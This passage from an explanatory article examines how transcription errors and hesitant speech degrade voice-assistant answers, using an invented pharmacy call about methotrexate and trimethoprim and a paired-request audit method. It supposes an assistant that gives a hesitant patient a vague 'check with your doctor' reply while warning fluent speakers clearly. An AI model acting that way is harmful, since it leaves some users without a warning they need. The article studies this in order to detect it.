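| Requiring a quotation | Details that the language model invented | Wrong words in the transcript |
| Keeping the audio | Mishearings that someone suspects | Mishearings that nobody suspects |
| Asking when unsure | Inaudible or implausible details | Plausible mistakes |
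| Comparing clean and noisy requests | Worse answers to careless or hesitant speech | Errors that affect both versions equally |

### One medication request, two failures

In an invented example, a patient phones a pharmacy's voice assistant and says, "Um, I'm on methotrexate, uh, fifteen milligrams once a week, and I've got a bladder infection. Can I take the, the trimethoprim I've got left over?" Methotrexate treats arthritis and some other conditions, and the antibiotic trimethoprim can make it dangerously toxic. The assistant should tell the patient not to take the trimethoprim and to speak to a pharmacist or doctor that day.

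Suppose the software writes "metformin", a diabetes drug, in place of "methotrexate". The assistant finds no dangerous combination and doesn't give the warning. A read-back would let the patient catch the mistake: "You take metformin, one five milligrams, once a week. Is that right?" Even without an answer, the assistant has a reason to question the drug name, because that would be a very strange dose of metformin.

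Now suppose the transcript is perfect. The assistant reads back methotrexate and the correct dose, and the patient confirms them. The assistant then replies, "It's best to check with your doctor before taking leftover antibiotics." If it would have clearly warned a more fluent patient about the combination, this patient got a worse answer because they spoke hesitantly. The reply is true, but the patient may take a tablet while waiting for an appointment, and nothing in the conversation shows that anything went wrong.

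An audit could find this. Suppose the pharmacy tests 500 pairs of requests, and the warning appears in 480 answers to the fluent versions but only 450 answers to the hesitant ones. To look for the cause of this 6-point gap, the pharmacy could check only the pairs where both read-backs were correct. If the gap almost disappears, misreading explains most of it. If it remains, the pharmacy should suspect a learned shift. There is little evidence so far that hesitation has this effect on current models, but read-backs alone would not detect it.

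### How far the results apply to deployed systems

Much of the evidence on typos and phrasing comes from small models answering one question at a time, and larger models are usually affected less. The evidence on medical notes is closer to real use, since Fox and colleagues tested commercial products and Jiang and colleagues used a large model. However, using a large model does not protect against a transcript that leaves out a word like "don't".

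Newer and larger models also remain sensitive to wording. In *This Treatment Works, Right?*, Yun, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave eight models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, summaries of clinical trials and asked positive or negative questions about the treatment, such as "Does X work for Y?" or "Does X not work for Y?" Two answers to the same positive question agreed 76.2% of the time on average, while answers to a positive and a negative question agreed 72.0% of the time. The wording had a clear effect, but nearly a quarter of the time the models reached different conclusions even when the question was identical. Auditors who ask each question only once could easily mistake this variation for an effect of noise in the input.

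Yun and colleagues also found no clear sign that positive or negative wording affected the models more in plain language than in technical language. All the questions were readable, so the study can't show how these models handle typos or mishearings.

In a longer conversation, a person can correct a wrong dose in the next sentence, which a single-question test doesn't allow. But in Yun and colleagues' study, repeated pressure from the user over several turns made the models' conclusions less consistent, and in τ-Voice, one misheard name could block every later step. Developers therefore need to test whole conversations, with the voices, microphones and background noise that the system will encounter.
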